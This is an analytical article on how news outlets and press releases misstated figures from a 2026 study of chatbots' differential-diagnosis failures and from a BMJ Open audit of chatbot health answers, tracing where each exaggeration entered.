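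Some evidence on that comparison already existed. Peter Attia MD cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, outscored both senior hospital doctors and doctors in training on clinical reasoning in standardised cases. That result makes it risky to infer from a test without doctors that the models lack something doctors have, though it doesn't establish that chatbots reason better than doctors about real patients.

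The release also does not mention that the researchers had switched off web search and optional reasoning settings, or that the models might have seen the cases in training. The Council of Science Editors' advice to describe such limitations is meant for journals, but the reasons for it apply equally to a hospital. The release does disclose one author's consultancy and the lead author's funding. It correctly reports that newer models generally beat older ones, and its central advice, that doctors should supervise any clinical use, matches the paper's.

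### What the Financial Times reported

The Financial Times published its report on 13 April, the day the study came out, under a headline in which chatbots "misdiagnose in over 80% of early medical cases". The article itself seems to have been more careful. AI Directory, a website that lists AI tools and publishes short news items, ran a summary that credits the newspaper as its source. The summary may leave out some of the reporting, including any comment from outside experts, but it contains several details that were not in the press release.

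According to AI Directory's summary, the researchers counted any response that was "not fully correct" as a failure. The summary describes differential diagnosis as suggesting a range of possible causes before all the details are known. Every model failed at this more than 80% of the time. For final diagnosis, failure rates fell to under 40%, and the best models were more than 90% accurate.

If these details came from the Financial Times, its account of final diagnosis was better than the hospital system's, because it gave the failure rate for the whole group and applied the 90% figure only to the best models. The newspaper must have used more than the press release, which contains neither the marking rule nor the 40% figure. Its reporter had probably read the paper before publication, as an embargo allows. In that case, someone at the newspaper knew the marking rule, but the person who wrote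 the headline may not have, since editors often write the headlines for other people's stories.

AI Directory wrote in its opening lines that chatbots got more than 80% of early-stage questions "wrong". It correctly defined a failure in the body of the article, but a reader who stopped at the opening lines would not have learned that "wrong" included answers that were nearly right.

According to AI Directory's summary, Anthropic and Google replied that their tools encourage users to consult professionals. The summary also cites OpenAI's usage policy, which prohibits using its services for medical advice that requires a licence unless a professional is involved. The summary includes no response from xAI or DeepSeek, whose models were also in the study.

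In these replies, none of the companies disputed the 80% figure or the word "misdiagnose", although they could fairly have objected that the study had no patients. OpenAI's objection to the Mount Sinai study, that the test did not reflect ordinary use, would also have been reasonable here because the models had no web search.

Advice to see a doctor can still reduce the risk, because a doctor can fill in what a chatbot's list leaves out. The study could not measure this protection because the students matched each answer to the manual's options, so a model got no credit for telling the patient to get medical help. But the advice does not improve the list itself, and some people will act on the list and ignore the advice.

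### Whether "misdiagnose" was a fair word

The result involved no patient and no mistaken conclusion, though the headline's verb implies both. At the differential stage, the models did not have to choose a single diagnosis.

The study's figures imply that models often failed the differential question in a case but then named the right disease. If each of the 29 cases had one differential question and one final question, a model that failed more than 80% of the differential questions gave answers that were not fully correct in at least 24 cases. With a failure rate below 40% on final diagnosis, it also named the right disease in at least 18 cases. Those counts add up to 42, so at least 13 of the 29 cases must be in both groups. The headline counts those 13 cases as misdiagnoses, even though the model went on to name the disease correctly. For a model that got 91% of the final diagnoses right,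 or about 26 of 29, the overlap is at least 21 cases.

The failure rate for final diagnosis is the study's closest figure to a misdiagnosis rate, because at that stage the models committed to a condition. It was under 40% for every model and apparently around 9% for the best-performing models. However, it was measured on written cases with the test results supplied.

The word "early" limits the claim to the stage before the test results and leaves room for the models to do better later. When the OECD's database entry dropped the word, the 80% seemed to apply to diagnosis in general. But "early medical cases" is ambiguous. It could mean cases of early disease, such as a small tumour, or a separate group of especially hard cases. In fact, the researchers took the low and high scores from different steps of the same 29 cases.

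The headline is defensible. Most readers do not know the term "differential diagnosis", and in ordinary English, diagnosing someone means working out what is wrong with them. Some journalists use the technical term in nearly the same way. The Washington Post article carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer introduced differential diagnosis as the doctor's task of determining "what, exactly, ails the patient". Under that definition, failing at differential diagnosis sounds much like misdiagnosis.

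A better argument concerns people who use chatbots at home. Someone who types in a few symptoms may never supply any test results, so the first answer may be the only one they get. If it leaves out the dangerous condition, the practical effect may be the same as a wrong diagnosis. Rao and colleagues encourage this reading when they write that language models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". A chatbot that offers one explanation when several are possible has in effect given a diagnosis, which may well be wrong.

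This argument supports a warning about early answers, but not the claim that chatbots misdiagnose in over 80% of early cases. Supporting that claim would require knowing how often the list omitted the patient's actual condition, or how often the model presented another condition as the answer. The paper's main text reports neither. Some of the failed lists may have included the right disease, so the share of seriously misleading first answers could be far below 80%.

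The newspaper could have used a more accurate phrase than "misdiagnose" without adding much length. According to the title of supersquirrel's post, the models failed in eight out of ten "early differential diagnosis cases", which is about as short as the newspaper's wording and keeps to the task that the researchers tested. Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, also reported failure rates above 80% for differential diagnosis. Neither phrase conveys the all-or-nothing rule, and "differential diagnosis" would puzzle many newspaper readers. But they could have looked it up, whereas "misdiagnose" seems to need no explanation.

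Other journalists soon attributed the word to the researchers. Rai (2026), in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, wrote on 14 April that the study had found that chatbots "misdiagnosed medical conditions". Kumar's item for Inshorts, published the same day, combined the two sources of error, with "misdiagnose" in the headline and the press release's figure of more than 90% for final diagnosis in the text.

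### Where exaggeration enters health news

Scientists often blame journalists for exaggerated health stories. Petroc Sumner and colleagues tested that belief in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, published in the BMJ in 2014. They collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities had issued in 2011, together with the original papers and 668 news stories. They compared the claims in the press releases and news stories with those in the papers.

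The researchers looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice to readers that went beyond the paper's, claims of cause and effect where the paper had found only a correlation, and conclusions about humans from research on animals. Many of the exaggerations were already in the press releases, and the news stories usually followed them.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it when the release did | News stories that contained it when the release did not |
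|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| From animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated releases attracted more coverage. Their study was observational, so it could not prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and journalists may have been tempted to overstate the same findings independently. Still, the differences were large, and a reporter with a few hours to write a story is likely to depend heavily on the release.

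The same group obtained a similar result for leading journals in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), using 534 press releases and 582 news stories. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, the odds that a news story did too were about 11 times as high, and for exaggerated advice they were 2.4 times as high. In the combined data from universities and journals, the researchers also found that caveats in a release did not reduce coverage, and that news stories were far more likely to include a caveat if the release had one.

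A randomised trial gave weaker support. Adams and colleagues, in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), worked with nine British press offices and 312 press releases. They randomly assigned some releases to have their causal claims matched to the evidence, or to carry an explicit statement about what the study could show about cause. The press offices did not always keep the changes. When releases were compared as assigned, 56% of news headlines matched the evidence in the corrected group and 52% in the other. When they were compared as issued, the figures were 60% and 32%, but this comparison was no longer random, because the offices that kept the changes may have differed from those that did not. Corrected releases did not lose coverage.

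The events of 13 April only partly fit this research. The claim that all models exceeded 90% on final diagnosis spread in the usual way, from a press release that differed from the paper to news stories such as Kumar's. The word "misdiagnose" did not come from the release, because the hospital system never used it. The closest of Sumner and colleagues' three categories is applying animal findings to humans, since the headline moved from written cases to what sounded like patients. In their sample, only 10% of news stories went from animals to humans when the release had not.

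Their method would also miss an overstatement in the paper itself, because it checks coverage against the paper. Rao and colleagues' claim that models settle too early on one answer goes further than their results, yet a press release or news story that repeated it would count as accurate. AI Directory's summary repeats the claim and attributes it to the researchers. The claim also makes "misdiagnose" seem natural, since a chatbot that settles on one answer can be wrong in the way a doctor can. Part of the headline's exaggeration may therefore have started with the researchers.

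The hospital system could have added to its press release that a model failed if it missed even one correct condition or included an incorrect one. Given the findings on caveats, that sentence would probably have reached some of the reporters who worked only from the release. It might not have changed the Financial Times headline, because the newspaper seems to have known the rule already.

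## 14 to 16 April 2026: how other outlets repeated the claim and whom they credited

By the morning of 14 April, journalists covering the study could draw on the paper, the hospital system's press release and the Financial Times article. Later coverage used details from all three. The phrase "appropriate differential diagnosis" and the claim that every model exceeded 90% on final diagnosis come from the release. Reporters who gave a failure rate below 40% on final diagnosis, with only the best models above 90% accuracy, probably drew on the Financial Times or the paper's data. The total of 16,254 responses and the list of limitations are in the paper but not in the release. Many reporters combined two of these sources, so the same article could contain both careful and incorrect statements.

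### What the reports said had failed

Health care trade publications mostly named the task correctly. Fierce Healthcare's headline was *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. It also quoted the paper's conclusion that the models did poorly on differentials "relative to other reasoning stages", the qualification that Mass General Brigham had dropped. It reported that the researchers had disabled web search and reasoning settings and could not rule out that the models had seen the cases before.

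HealthDay (2026) opened its 16 April report by contrasting high accuracy on final diagnoses with poorer performance on differentials, and it took most of its numbers from the paper. TechTarget's headline, *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*, contained no percentage. The article explained differentials with an example from Marc Succi, the study's corresponding author, who said that heart failure and asthma can cause similar symptoms, so a doctor lists both and then orders tests to tell them apart.

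Two shorter items for clinicians on 14 April took the same approach. epocrates' *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (2026) gave the models' weak differential diagnoses as a reason not to rely on them without supervision. In *Large Language Models and Clinical Reasoning*, Hall (2026) introduced a video interview with Succi for the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging by asking whether the models could do clinical reasoning reliably.

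Becker's Hospital Review was less precise in its headline, *AI chatbots miss initial diagnoses 80% of the time*, than in the article itself. A missed diagnosis normally means that a doctor fails to detect a disease that the patient has. In the article's first sentence, Becker's wrote that the chatbots failed to "accurately generate a list of possible diagnoses", which is close to what the researchers measured.

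Becker's Hospital Review also reported that failure rates reached 100% for some models "in certain scenarios". If those scenarios were the age groups into which Rao and colleagues divided the cases, the figure is less alarming than it looks, because some groups would contain only a few of the 29 cases. A model with an 80% chance of failing each differential question would fail all three in a group of three cases about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

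Iraola Iribarren's article for the broadcaster Euronews, *AI fails at primary patient diagnosis more than 80% of the time*, used the correct term in the body but not in the headline. In hospital records, "primary diagnosis" means the main condition for which a patient received care, which is much closer to the study's final diagnosis. A doctor who read only the headline could have concluded that the models failed at the task they did best. The article also described the researchers' summary score as covering "an initial diagnosis", whereas the press release used "potential diagnoses".

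The Indian newspaper Business Standard made the strongest claim. Rai (2026), in *Relying on AI for health advice?*, went beyond the word "misdiagnosed" and wrote that the chatbots failed to provide "the correct diagnosis" in over 80% of early cases. At the differential stage, the manual's questions usually have several right answers rather than a single correct diagnosis.

Rai also reported that even when the correct answer appeared, the models often did not rank it as the most likely. This finding is not in the paper's main text, and the researchers used select-all-that-apply questions, which have no ranking. Doctors often put the most likely condition first, and DistilINFO, a health information site, defined a differential diagnosis as a "ranked list". Someone who knew that convention could have assumed that the researchers had scored the order.

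According to Rai, the study confirmed that AI tends to generate many possibilities and has trouble choosing among them. Rao and colleagues wrote almost the opposite, that language models settle too early on a single answer. The article also included Meta among the companies whose models the researchers tested, although the paper lists no Meta models. It also said that doctors consistently outperform AI in earlier research, which conflicts with the 2024 study in which GPT-4 outscored hospital doctors on standardised cases.

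The table compares the headline or opening of seven reports with what the body of each report said had failed. The sources in the last column are inferred from wording and numbers.

| Report | Date | Headline or opening | What failed, according to the text | Apparent source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rai, Business Standard | 14 April | "80% early diagnoses go wrong" | "The correct diagnosis" in early cases | Financial Times, press release, some details from the paper |
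| Iraola Iribarren, Euronews | 14 April | "AI fails at primary patient diagnosis" | An appropriate differential diagnosis | Press release, with details from the paper |
| HealthDay | 16 April | Poorer performance on differential diagnoses | Differential diagnosis | Paper, with a quotation from the press release |
| Medical Economics | 16 April | "Can AI think like a physician?" | An appropriate differential diagnosis | Press release and interview |
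| Fierce Healthcare | Undated | "continually struggle with differential diagnoses" | An appropriate differential diagnosis | Press release and paper |
| TechTarget | Undated | "LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning" | Appropriate differential diagnoses | Press release, paper and interview |
| Becker's Hospital Review | Undated | "miss initial diagnoses 80% of the time" | An accurate list of possible diagnoses | Paper |

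Some reports that used the right term gave the wrong numbers. Fierce Healthcare, TechTarget and Medical Economics, a magazine for physicians, all repeated the press release's claim that the models exceeded 90% on final diagnosis. Rai, whose description of the early stage was the least accurate, correctly reported failure rates below 40% for final diagnosis and attributed 90% accuracy only to the best models. Iraola Iribarren gave success rates from around 60% to over 90%, depending on the model. Becker's Hospital Review reported failure rates as low as 9% for the best models, and The Register reported the same result as a 91% success rate for the leading models.

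This is probably because the two errors started in different places. The exaggerated 90% was in the press release, which the trade publications relied on, and "misdiagnose" was in the Financial Times headline. A reporter who didn't use one of these sources avoided its error but could still repeat the other.

Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget both reported that ChatGPT had been about 72% accurate in the researchers' 2023 study. Neither gave the closest equivalent for the new models, their overall accuracy of 81% to 90%. TechTarget instead gave the summary scores, 78% for the leaders and 64% for the weakest model. A reader who compared those with the old 72% would conclude that chatbots had hardly improved in three years and that some had become worse. The article did not explain that the summary score is lower because it multiplies accuracies together.

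Reports of every type quoted the lead author, Arya Rao, who said in the press release that the models were "great at naming a final diagnosis once the data is complete" but struggled at the start of a case, "when there isn't much information". Fierce Healthcare, HealthDay, Iraola Iribarren and Rai all printed the quotation, so even Business Standard's readers learned of the contrast between early and late stages. However, it also made it sound as if the models had less information at the early stage than they did, at least if the other cases supply as much before the differential question as the manual's leg case does.

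### Who reported the marking rule

None of the seven reports in the table explained that a list with one omission counted as a failure. Fierce Healthcare and Becker's Hospital Review came close by mentioning that medical students had scored the answers against the manual. A reader would naturally assume from this that a mostly correct answer earned most of the credit.

Among the earliest accounts, AI Directory's summary of the Financial Times article included the scoring rule. 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* included it a few days later, on 20 April. It defined the failure rate in the paper's own terms, as the share of questions "not answered fully correctly". It also explained that the questions asked for every correct option, so an attentive doctor could work out why the rate was so high.

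Even so, 2 Minute Medicine made other mistakes. It presented the researchers' interpretation that the models settled too early on single answers as a finding. It also reported that GPT-4o had an advantage of 0.12 on final diagnosis, with a confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.07. A confidence interval is a range of plausible values around an estimate, so it should include 0.12. The reported interval belongs to a different comparison, for Claude 4.5 Opus.

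The rule was easy to miss. Rao and colleagues state it in one sentence of their methods and define the failure rate only near the end of their results. The short question-and-answer summary at the top of the paper includes neither. A reporter who read only the summary, the conclusion and the press release would not have seen the rule or had any reason to suspect that "failed" had a special meaning.

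In Healthcare Innovation's interview, *Implications of AI Chatbots Performing Poorly at Differential Diagnosis*, Succi said the models failed to get "the full list" of possible conditions in more than four out of five attempts. "Full" is more accurate than the hospital system's "appropriate", because readers can tell from it that an incomplete list counted as a failure. It still leaves out that a list also failed if it included a condition the manual rules out.

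### What Marc Succi told reporters

Several trade publications interviewed Succi, so their readers got more than the press release. Some of his claims went beyond the paper, and the interviewers seldom challenged them in print.

TechTarget quoted Succi's description of the test, in which a model "has to form its own differential", then "order its own lab test" and use the results to make a diagnosis. The study only partly reproduced this process, which is how a doctor works. The models answered questions about which tests to order, but their answers did not determine what information they received next.

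His remark that the models had to form their own differential also suggests that they did not see the manual's answer options and had to think of the conditions themselves. But this is weak evidence, because he made the remark in the same loose description as the claim about ordering tests.

The longest interview was Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026), published on 16 April. Succi argued that a correct final diagnosis can still be a problem if the model orders too many tests to reach it. He asked whether it might delay a stroke patient's care by an hour while it worked through "differentials that should not have been there". His worry is reasonable, and he explains better than most of the coverage why a differential matters even when the final answer is right. But the study did not measure delays, costs or unnecessary tests.

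The stroke example also fits poorly with the paper. A model that pursues conditions it should have excluded has made its list too long, but Rao and colleagues wrote that the models settle on one answer too soon. The 80% figure counts both mistakes together, so it gives little support to either account of the models' weakness.

Succi told Medical Economics that the models "still cannot reason with limited information the way a doctor can". No doctors took the test, so the study cannot support that comparison. He also said differential diagnosis had not improved much since 2023. The models' accuracy on it had probably risen by more than ten percentage points, although the gap between it and other tasks had hardly changed.

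In its introduction, Medical Economics called the difference between 90% and 80% "the gap between a search engine and a clinician" and attributed the argument to the researchers. The two numbers were counted differently, and the difference between them is not evidence about clinicians. The magazine printed no questions about how the students marked the lists or how well a doctor would have done.

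Healthcare Innovation asked Succi whether chatbots could get better at differential diagnosis. He said he had expected them to do better, and he believed the weakness was an inherent limit of language models because they predict patterns and need as much information as possible to do so. The study cannot establish this, because it compared the answers of finished products, and a shared weakness could also come from their training, the wording of the questions or strict marking. Later in the interview, Succi seemed to allow that they could improve. He said the technology might be good enough in five to 20 years, although he expected large-scale use to take decades.

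His practical advice was consistent across the interviews and closer to the evidence. He would use chatbots for low-risk work such as visit notes, billing and explanations for patients, where a mistake may cost money but does not injure anyone. For diagnosis, test orders or prescriptions, he wanted doctors to examine the output critically. TechTarget also quoted him: "There's no room for errors." Human doctors could not meet that standard either if it were taken literally, but it explains why a researcher might choose a marking rule that gives no credit for a nearly complete list.

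### An outside expert in Spain

Few of the first reports quoted anyone who had not worked on the study. Euronews did, taking its expert's comments from *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis*, a page published by Science Media Centre Spain, which supplies journalists with scientists' and doctors' reactions to new research. The page is dated 13 April at 17:00 Spanish time, or 11 a.m. in Boston. Such a detailed assessment on the day of publication suggests that the expert had read the paper in advance, under embargo.

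The expert was Susana Manso García, a general practitioner and member of a working group on AI in the Spanish Society of Family and Community Medicine. She praised the study's methods, the number of models and the use of realistic cases. She thought its most important result was that models which did reasonably well at final diagnosis failed at differential diagnosis, and that this should temper enthusiasm based on exam scores.

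She also listed limitations that most news reports left out. She told Science Media Centre Spain that the study "does not allow conclusions to be drawn regarding the actual impact on patients". She noted that written cases leave out the conversation between doctor and patient, and that the models might have seen these cases in training. The models also had no access to external tools, which could have made them perform worse than they would in a real system. She added that the new summary score had not been widely validated.

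A reporter who used the page could therefore have told readers within hours of publication that the study did not measure harm to patients. Iraola Iribarren quoted only the conclusions, in which Manso García called AI a promising tool but human judgement indispensable, noted the study's warning against unsupervised clinical decisions, and advised people to use the technology with caution and consult a professional about any health concern. Euronews introduced her comments as "a clear message for the public". Manso García had asked for a message that was "clear and balanced", and had begun it with what language models do well, such as explaining medical information and organising data. Euronews left out those examples and the limitations, so its account of her assessment was mostly a warning about chatbots.

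Manso García's account also has weaknesses. She did not mention the all-or-nothing marking. She said the study highlighted hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), but Rao and colleagues mention them only as an existing concern and did not measure them. She also contrasted the study with tests that use closed-ended questions, but the manual's questions have fixed answer options too. They differ from those tests because a question can have several correct answers and the case develops between questions.

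### Mass General Brigham or Harvard

Seven reports credited the study to Mass General Brigham: those by Fierce Healthcare, TechTarget, Medical Economics, Healthcare Innovation, Becker's Hospital Review and Iraola Iribarren, and The Week's *Are AI chatbots giving you the wrong diagnosis?* (2026). The Week, an Indian magazine, gave the figure in its headline as 50% instead of 80%. It also called the institution "Massachusetts General Brigham", which merges the hospital system's name with that of Massachusetts General Hospital, one of its founding hospitals.

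Some reports credited no institution with the research. Science Media Centre Spain referred to "a team from the United States", and 2 Minute Medicine named only Rao and colleagues. Rai mentioned Mass General Brigham only as the place where Rao was a researcher.

Several reports correctly mentioned Harvard as the university of one author, Rao, rather than as the institution that carried out the study. Fierce Healthcare described her as an MD-PhD student at Harvard Medical School, as the press release had. TechTarget placed her in the joint MD-PhD programme of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. DistilINFO quoted "Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School".

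HealthDay is the borderline case. It credited the research to "Arya S. Rao, from Harvard Medical School in Boston, and colleagues" and never mentioned Mass General Brigham. The description is accurate, and medical news services often identify a study by its first author and that author's institution. But a reader who knew nothing else about the study, or a journalist rewriting the item, would reasonably call it a Harvard study.

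HealthDay probably differs from the other trade publications because they used different sources. The press release mentions Harvard only as Rao's school and in a closing paragraph about the hospital system, while the paper lists Harvard's medical school first among the affiliations. Journals commonly number affiliations in the order they appear in the author list, so Harvard's first place doesn't show that it led the study and may mean only that the first author is a student there.

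The press release describes all 17 authors as Mass General Brigham authors and does not mention the other medical schools listed in the paper. This gives the hospital system somewhat more credit than the paper's list of affiliations does.

Only one of the reports credited Harvard Medical School with the study itself. Pulse Uganda's *AI is getting 80% of medical diagnoses wrong*, published on 7 May, called it "research done by Harvard Medical School" and mentioned no other institution, so the credit is incomplete at best. The article also said that the systems had tried "to diagnose patients" and that the symptoms were "presented by patients", although the study used written cases.

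According to Pulse Uganda, "the research team" said that AI "excels at identifying final diagnoses when data is complete" but cannot yet make decisions for patients without medical professionals. The first part closely resembles Rao's quotation in the press release, and the second resembles the paper's conclusion about unsupervised use, but the wording matches neither. Someone may have translated the two statements into another language, joined them, and translated the result back into English. If so, Pulse Uganda could also have taken the credit to Harvard from the article in that language.

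Harvard is far better known outside the United States than Mass General Brigham, so crediting Harvard may make a striking percentage seem more authoritative. It also directs readers' questions to the wrong institution. Mass General Brigham issued the press release, so anyone who wanted a correction to the claim that every model exceeded 90% on final diagnosis would have to ask Mass General Brigham.

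These reports are too few and too similar to show how often the world's press credited Harvard. Nearly all are in English, and several come from American trade publications whose readers are likely to know the hospital system. The main exception is *¿Es un chatbot tu médico?*, a Spanish version of the Washington Post article in the Argentine newspaper La Nación. It defines "diagnóstico diferencial" much as the English text does, as determining precisely what ails the patient, and so repeats the confusion between a list of possibilities and a diagnosis.

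## Mid-April 2026: where the 40% and 50% figures came from

Some people who read about the study later in the week saw an error rate of 40% or 50% instead of 80%. The 40% figure also comes from the study, although at least two outlets misreported it. The 50% figure has no basis in the paper and may come from a different chatbot study that a British journal published one day later.

### How "less than 40%" became 40%

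Becker's Hospital Review and Iraola Iribarren both correctly reported the range of failure rates for final diagnosis, from about 9% for the best models to less than 40% for the weakest.

In the Futurism article, Tangermann left out "less than" and wrote that the chatbots "still failed 40 percent of the time". This turned an upper limit, which only the weakest models came near, into the result for all of them. NewsBytes, an Indian news site, repeated the figure.

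The paper's main text gives no average failure rate for final diagnosis, but a rough estimate is possible. Peter Attia MD puts the models' accuracy on final diagnosis and management at about 85% to 95%, with partial credit. Suppose that each final question had five options and that the students marked it as the team had in 2023. A wrong answer would then still earn 60% of the marks and lose 40%, so dividing the lost marks by 0.4 gives the failure rate:

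- with 95% accuracy, 0.05 / 0.4 = 12.5%
- with 90% accuracy, 0.10 / 0.4 = 25%
- with 85% accuracy, 0.15 / 0.4 = 37.5%

The ends of this range are close to the reported failure rates of 9% and just under 40%, so the assumptions are probably roughly right. A model in the middle of the range would have named the wrong disease about a quarter of the time, or in about seven of the 29 cases, compared with nearly twelve under Tangermann's figure.

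Tangermann also misdescribed the cases. Rao and colleagues asked about the same 29 cases at several stages, but Tangermann applied the 80% to ambiguous symptoms and the 40% to "more straightforward cases" with examination findings and lab results, which would lead a reader to picture two groups of patients. By that description, the man with the swollen calf in the manual's leg case would be an ambiguous case before the ultrasound and a straightforward one after it, though his illness had not changed.

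The final-diagnosis figures cover all 29 cases, both easy and hard. "Straightforward" may only have been a loose way of saying that a case is easier to solve once the results are in, but most readers would take it to mean a simple illness. A chatbot that failed 40% of the time on simple illnesses would be much worse than the ones in the study.

Medical Economics and TechTarget made the opposite mistake when they repeated the press release's 90% figure for all the models. Readers of Medical Economics would have thought a typical chatbot got fewer than one in ten final diagnoses wrong, while readers of Futurism would have thought it got four in ten wrong. Tangermann quoted Marc Succi's statement from the press release, so Futurism probably had the 90% claim too, but its article left it out.

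### The "50% error risk" in The Week

The Indian magazine The Week ran its 18 April article under a headline ending "Study flags 50% error risk", but the article contains no such result. It gives failure rates above 80% for differential diagnosis, with some as high as 90% to 100%, and below 40% for final diagnosis.

The 50% in The Week's headline does not appear in the article. The article is otherwise one of the more careful accounts of the study, and it includes most of the limitations that Rao and colleagues acknowledged.

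The paper's main text does not contain the 50% figure either. The average failure rate across all five question types might be near 50%, because the rates for the other three types fell between those for differential and final diagnosis. But Rao and colleagues do not report that average in the main text, and a headline writer is unlikely to have calculated it.

### The BMJ Open audit

Another study published that week produced a figure of about 50%. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026), it appeared online on 14 April in the medical journal BMJ Open. Nicholas Tiller, a researcher at Harbor-UCLA Medical Center in California, and his colleagues had audited how chatbots answer questions on health subjects that attract misinformation, without asking the chatbots to diagnose anyone.

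The team tested ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok in February 2025. Each chatbot answered ten questions on each of five subjects (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance), for 50 answers per chatbot and 250 in all. The Philadelphia Inquirer gives two of the questions, whether 5G causes cancer and how much raw milk a person should drink for its health benefits. The raw milk question is worded as if there are benefits, so a good answer has to challenge that assumption.

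Tiller and colleagues designed such questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or towards advice that doctors would warn against, a method they describe as "adversarial-like". Some questions were closed, often with one correct answer, and others were open-ended and usually called for a list.

Two experts on each subject rated the answers as non-problematic, somewhat problematic or highly problematic. BMJ Group's press release of 15 April, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment, or to harm, if followed without professional guidance. The experts considered accuracy and completeness, and also looked for false balance, where a chatbot presents a scientific claim and an unscientific one as if the evidence for them were similar.

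By this standard, Tiller and colleagues found that 124 of the 250 answers (49.6%) were problematic. They rated 75 (30%) as somewhat problematic and 49 (19.6%) as highly problematic. The five chatbots did not differ significantly in overall quality, and they nearly always answered with confidence. The only two refusals came from Meta AI, to questions about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. Tiller told The Philadelphia Inquirer that both refusals were reasonable and that chatbots should admit more often that they do not know something.

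The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of open-ended and closed questions. According to BMJ Group, the open-ended prompts produced 40 highly problematic answers and 51 non-problematic ones. Eickhoff, a professor of medical data science at the University of Tübingen, covered the audit in *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. The reprint by the Australian site The New Daily gives the highly problematic share as 32% for open-ended questions and 7% for closed ones. Forty answers are 32% of 125, so half of the 250 questions must have been open-ended. That means 74 of the 125 open-ended answers (59%) were problematic, compared with 50 of the 125 closed ones (40%).

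The overall rate also depended on the choice of subjects. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, where The New Daily reports that roughly a quarter of the answers were problematic. If so, those two subjects account for about 25 of the 124 problematic answers, and the other 99 or so came from the 150 answers on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, a rate of about two in three.

The researchers acknowledge that their adversarial method may have overstated the problem, since people do not always ask misleading questions. They also tested only five chatbots, in a field that changes quickly. The chatbots' answers were 14 months old when the audit was published. The New Daily adds that the chatbots were free versions and that paid or newer ones might do better.

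Eickhoff argued in the same article that the test conditions still "reflect how people actually use these tools", because most people use the free versions and do not word their health questions carefully. The point about free versions is fair. But a carelessly worded question is different from one researchers designed to mislead a chatbot, and the audit did not measure how often people ask questions like the researchers'. The audit is good evidence that chatbots often fail to correct health misinformation when a question invites it, but it cannot show that half of all chatbot health answers are bad.

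### Did The Week confuse the two studies?

The audit may explain The Week's headline, since an editor who had read about both studies could easily have put the audit's number above an article about the diagnosis study. Both studies tested general-purpose chatbots on medical questions, and both included models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. They appeared a day apart, and the BMJ Group's press release headline began "Half of answers". HealthDay reported on the diagnosis study on 16 April and on the audit the next day.

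There is no direct evidence that The Week's figure came from the audit. Its article does not mention the audit, and other figures near 50% had already been published. Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, had reported that ChatGPT Health understated the urgency of 52% of emergency cases in the study with an author at Mount Sinai. A 2024 Tech.co article, headlined "ChatGPT Gets Medical Diagnosis Wrong Half of the Time", covered a test in which the chatbot chose the correct diagnosis 49% of the time. Its wording is closer to The Week's than the audit's is, since both headlines are about wrong diagnoses, but it was more than a year and a half old. The audit is the likelier source because of its timing, though someone may also have made the number up or mistyped it.

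### Mistakes about the audit's own figures

Journalists also misreported the audit. The headline over Eickhoff's article called half of the answers "wrong", which is stronger than the audit's rating of "problematic", since an answer could earn that rating by leaving out something important. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, used the figure correctly in *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The article gave the exact percentages, explained that the researchers had tried to steer the chatbots towards misinformation, and noted that this might have inflated the result.

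AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Please don’t trust your chatbot for medical advice* that "nearly half of the responses were highly problematic". The actual share was about a fifth; nearly half were problematic to some degree.

The Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer erred in the other direction, reporting that one in five "of the ones that were wrong" were dangerous. That would be about 25 of the 124 problematic answers. But the audit's 19.6% is a share of all 250 answers, so 49 were highly problematic, or about two in five of the problematic answers. Although otherwise a warning, the article understated the number of potentially dangerous answers by about half.

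Another mistake came from the journal's publisher. BMJ Group wrote that 29 of Grok's 50 answers, or 58%, were highly problematic. Eickhoff gave 58% as the share of Grok's answers that were problematic at all, and the audit's statistics support this version. If the 49 highly problematic answers had been spread evenly, each chatbot would have had 9.8. Tiller and colleagues report a z-score of 2.07 for Grok, which means that its count was 2.07 standard deviations above the expected number. The usual formula gives the standard deviation:

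√(9.8 × 0.8 × 0.804) ≈ 2.51

Here 0.8 is the share of answers that came from the other four chatbots, and 0.804 is the share that were not highly problematic. Grok's count was then about 9.8 + 2.07 × 2.51, or almost exactly 15, so about 30% of its answers were highly problematic. The press release's figure was nearly double that, but a count of 29 would have given a z-score above 7.

Another 40% figure came from the audit. The researchers asked the chatbots for scientific references and scored each one for completeness. The median score was 40%. ScienceUpFirst, a Canadian campaign against misinformation, misreported this in a summary with the same title as the audit, *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*. It said the chatbots returned "accurate, error-free scientific references in only 40% of cases". But a reference that scores 40% for completeness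 has most of its details missing or wrong. According to The New Daily, no chatbot produced a fully accurate list of references in 25 attempts.

### 95%, 35% and 90%: numbers from several studies in one article

Articles that covered several studies at once added to the confusion. The technology site Gadget Review ran da Costa's article, *AI Chatbots Fail Medical Diagnosis Test 80% of the Time*, with a subheading that said chatbots achieve 95% accuracy in laboratory tests but drop to 35% when users give incomplete symptoms. Those two numbers come from the Oxford experiment in Nature Medicine, in which chatbots working alone got the right medical answer almost 95% of the time and people using them did so less than 35% of the time. The 80% in the headline comes from the study by Rao and colleagues, but a reader would naturally connect it with the other two numbers.

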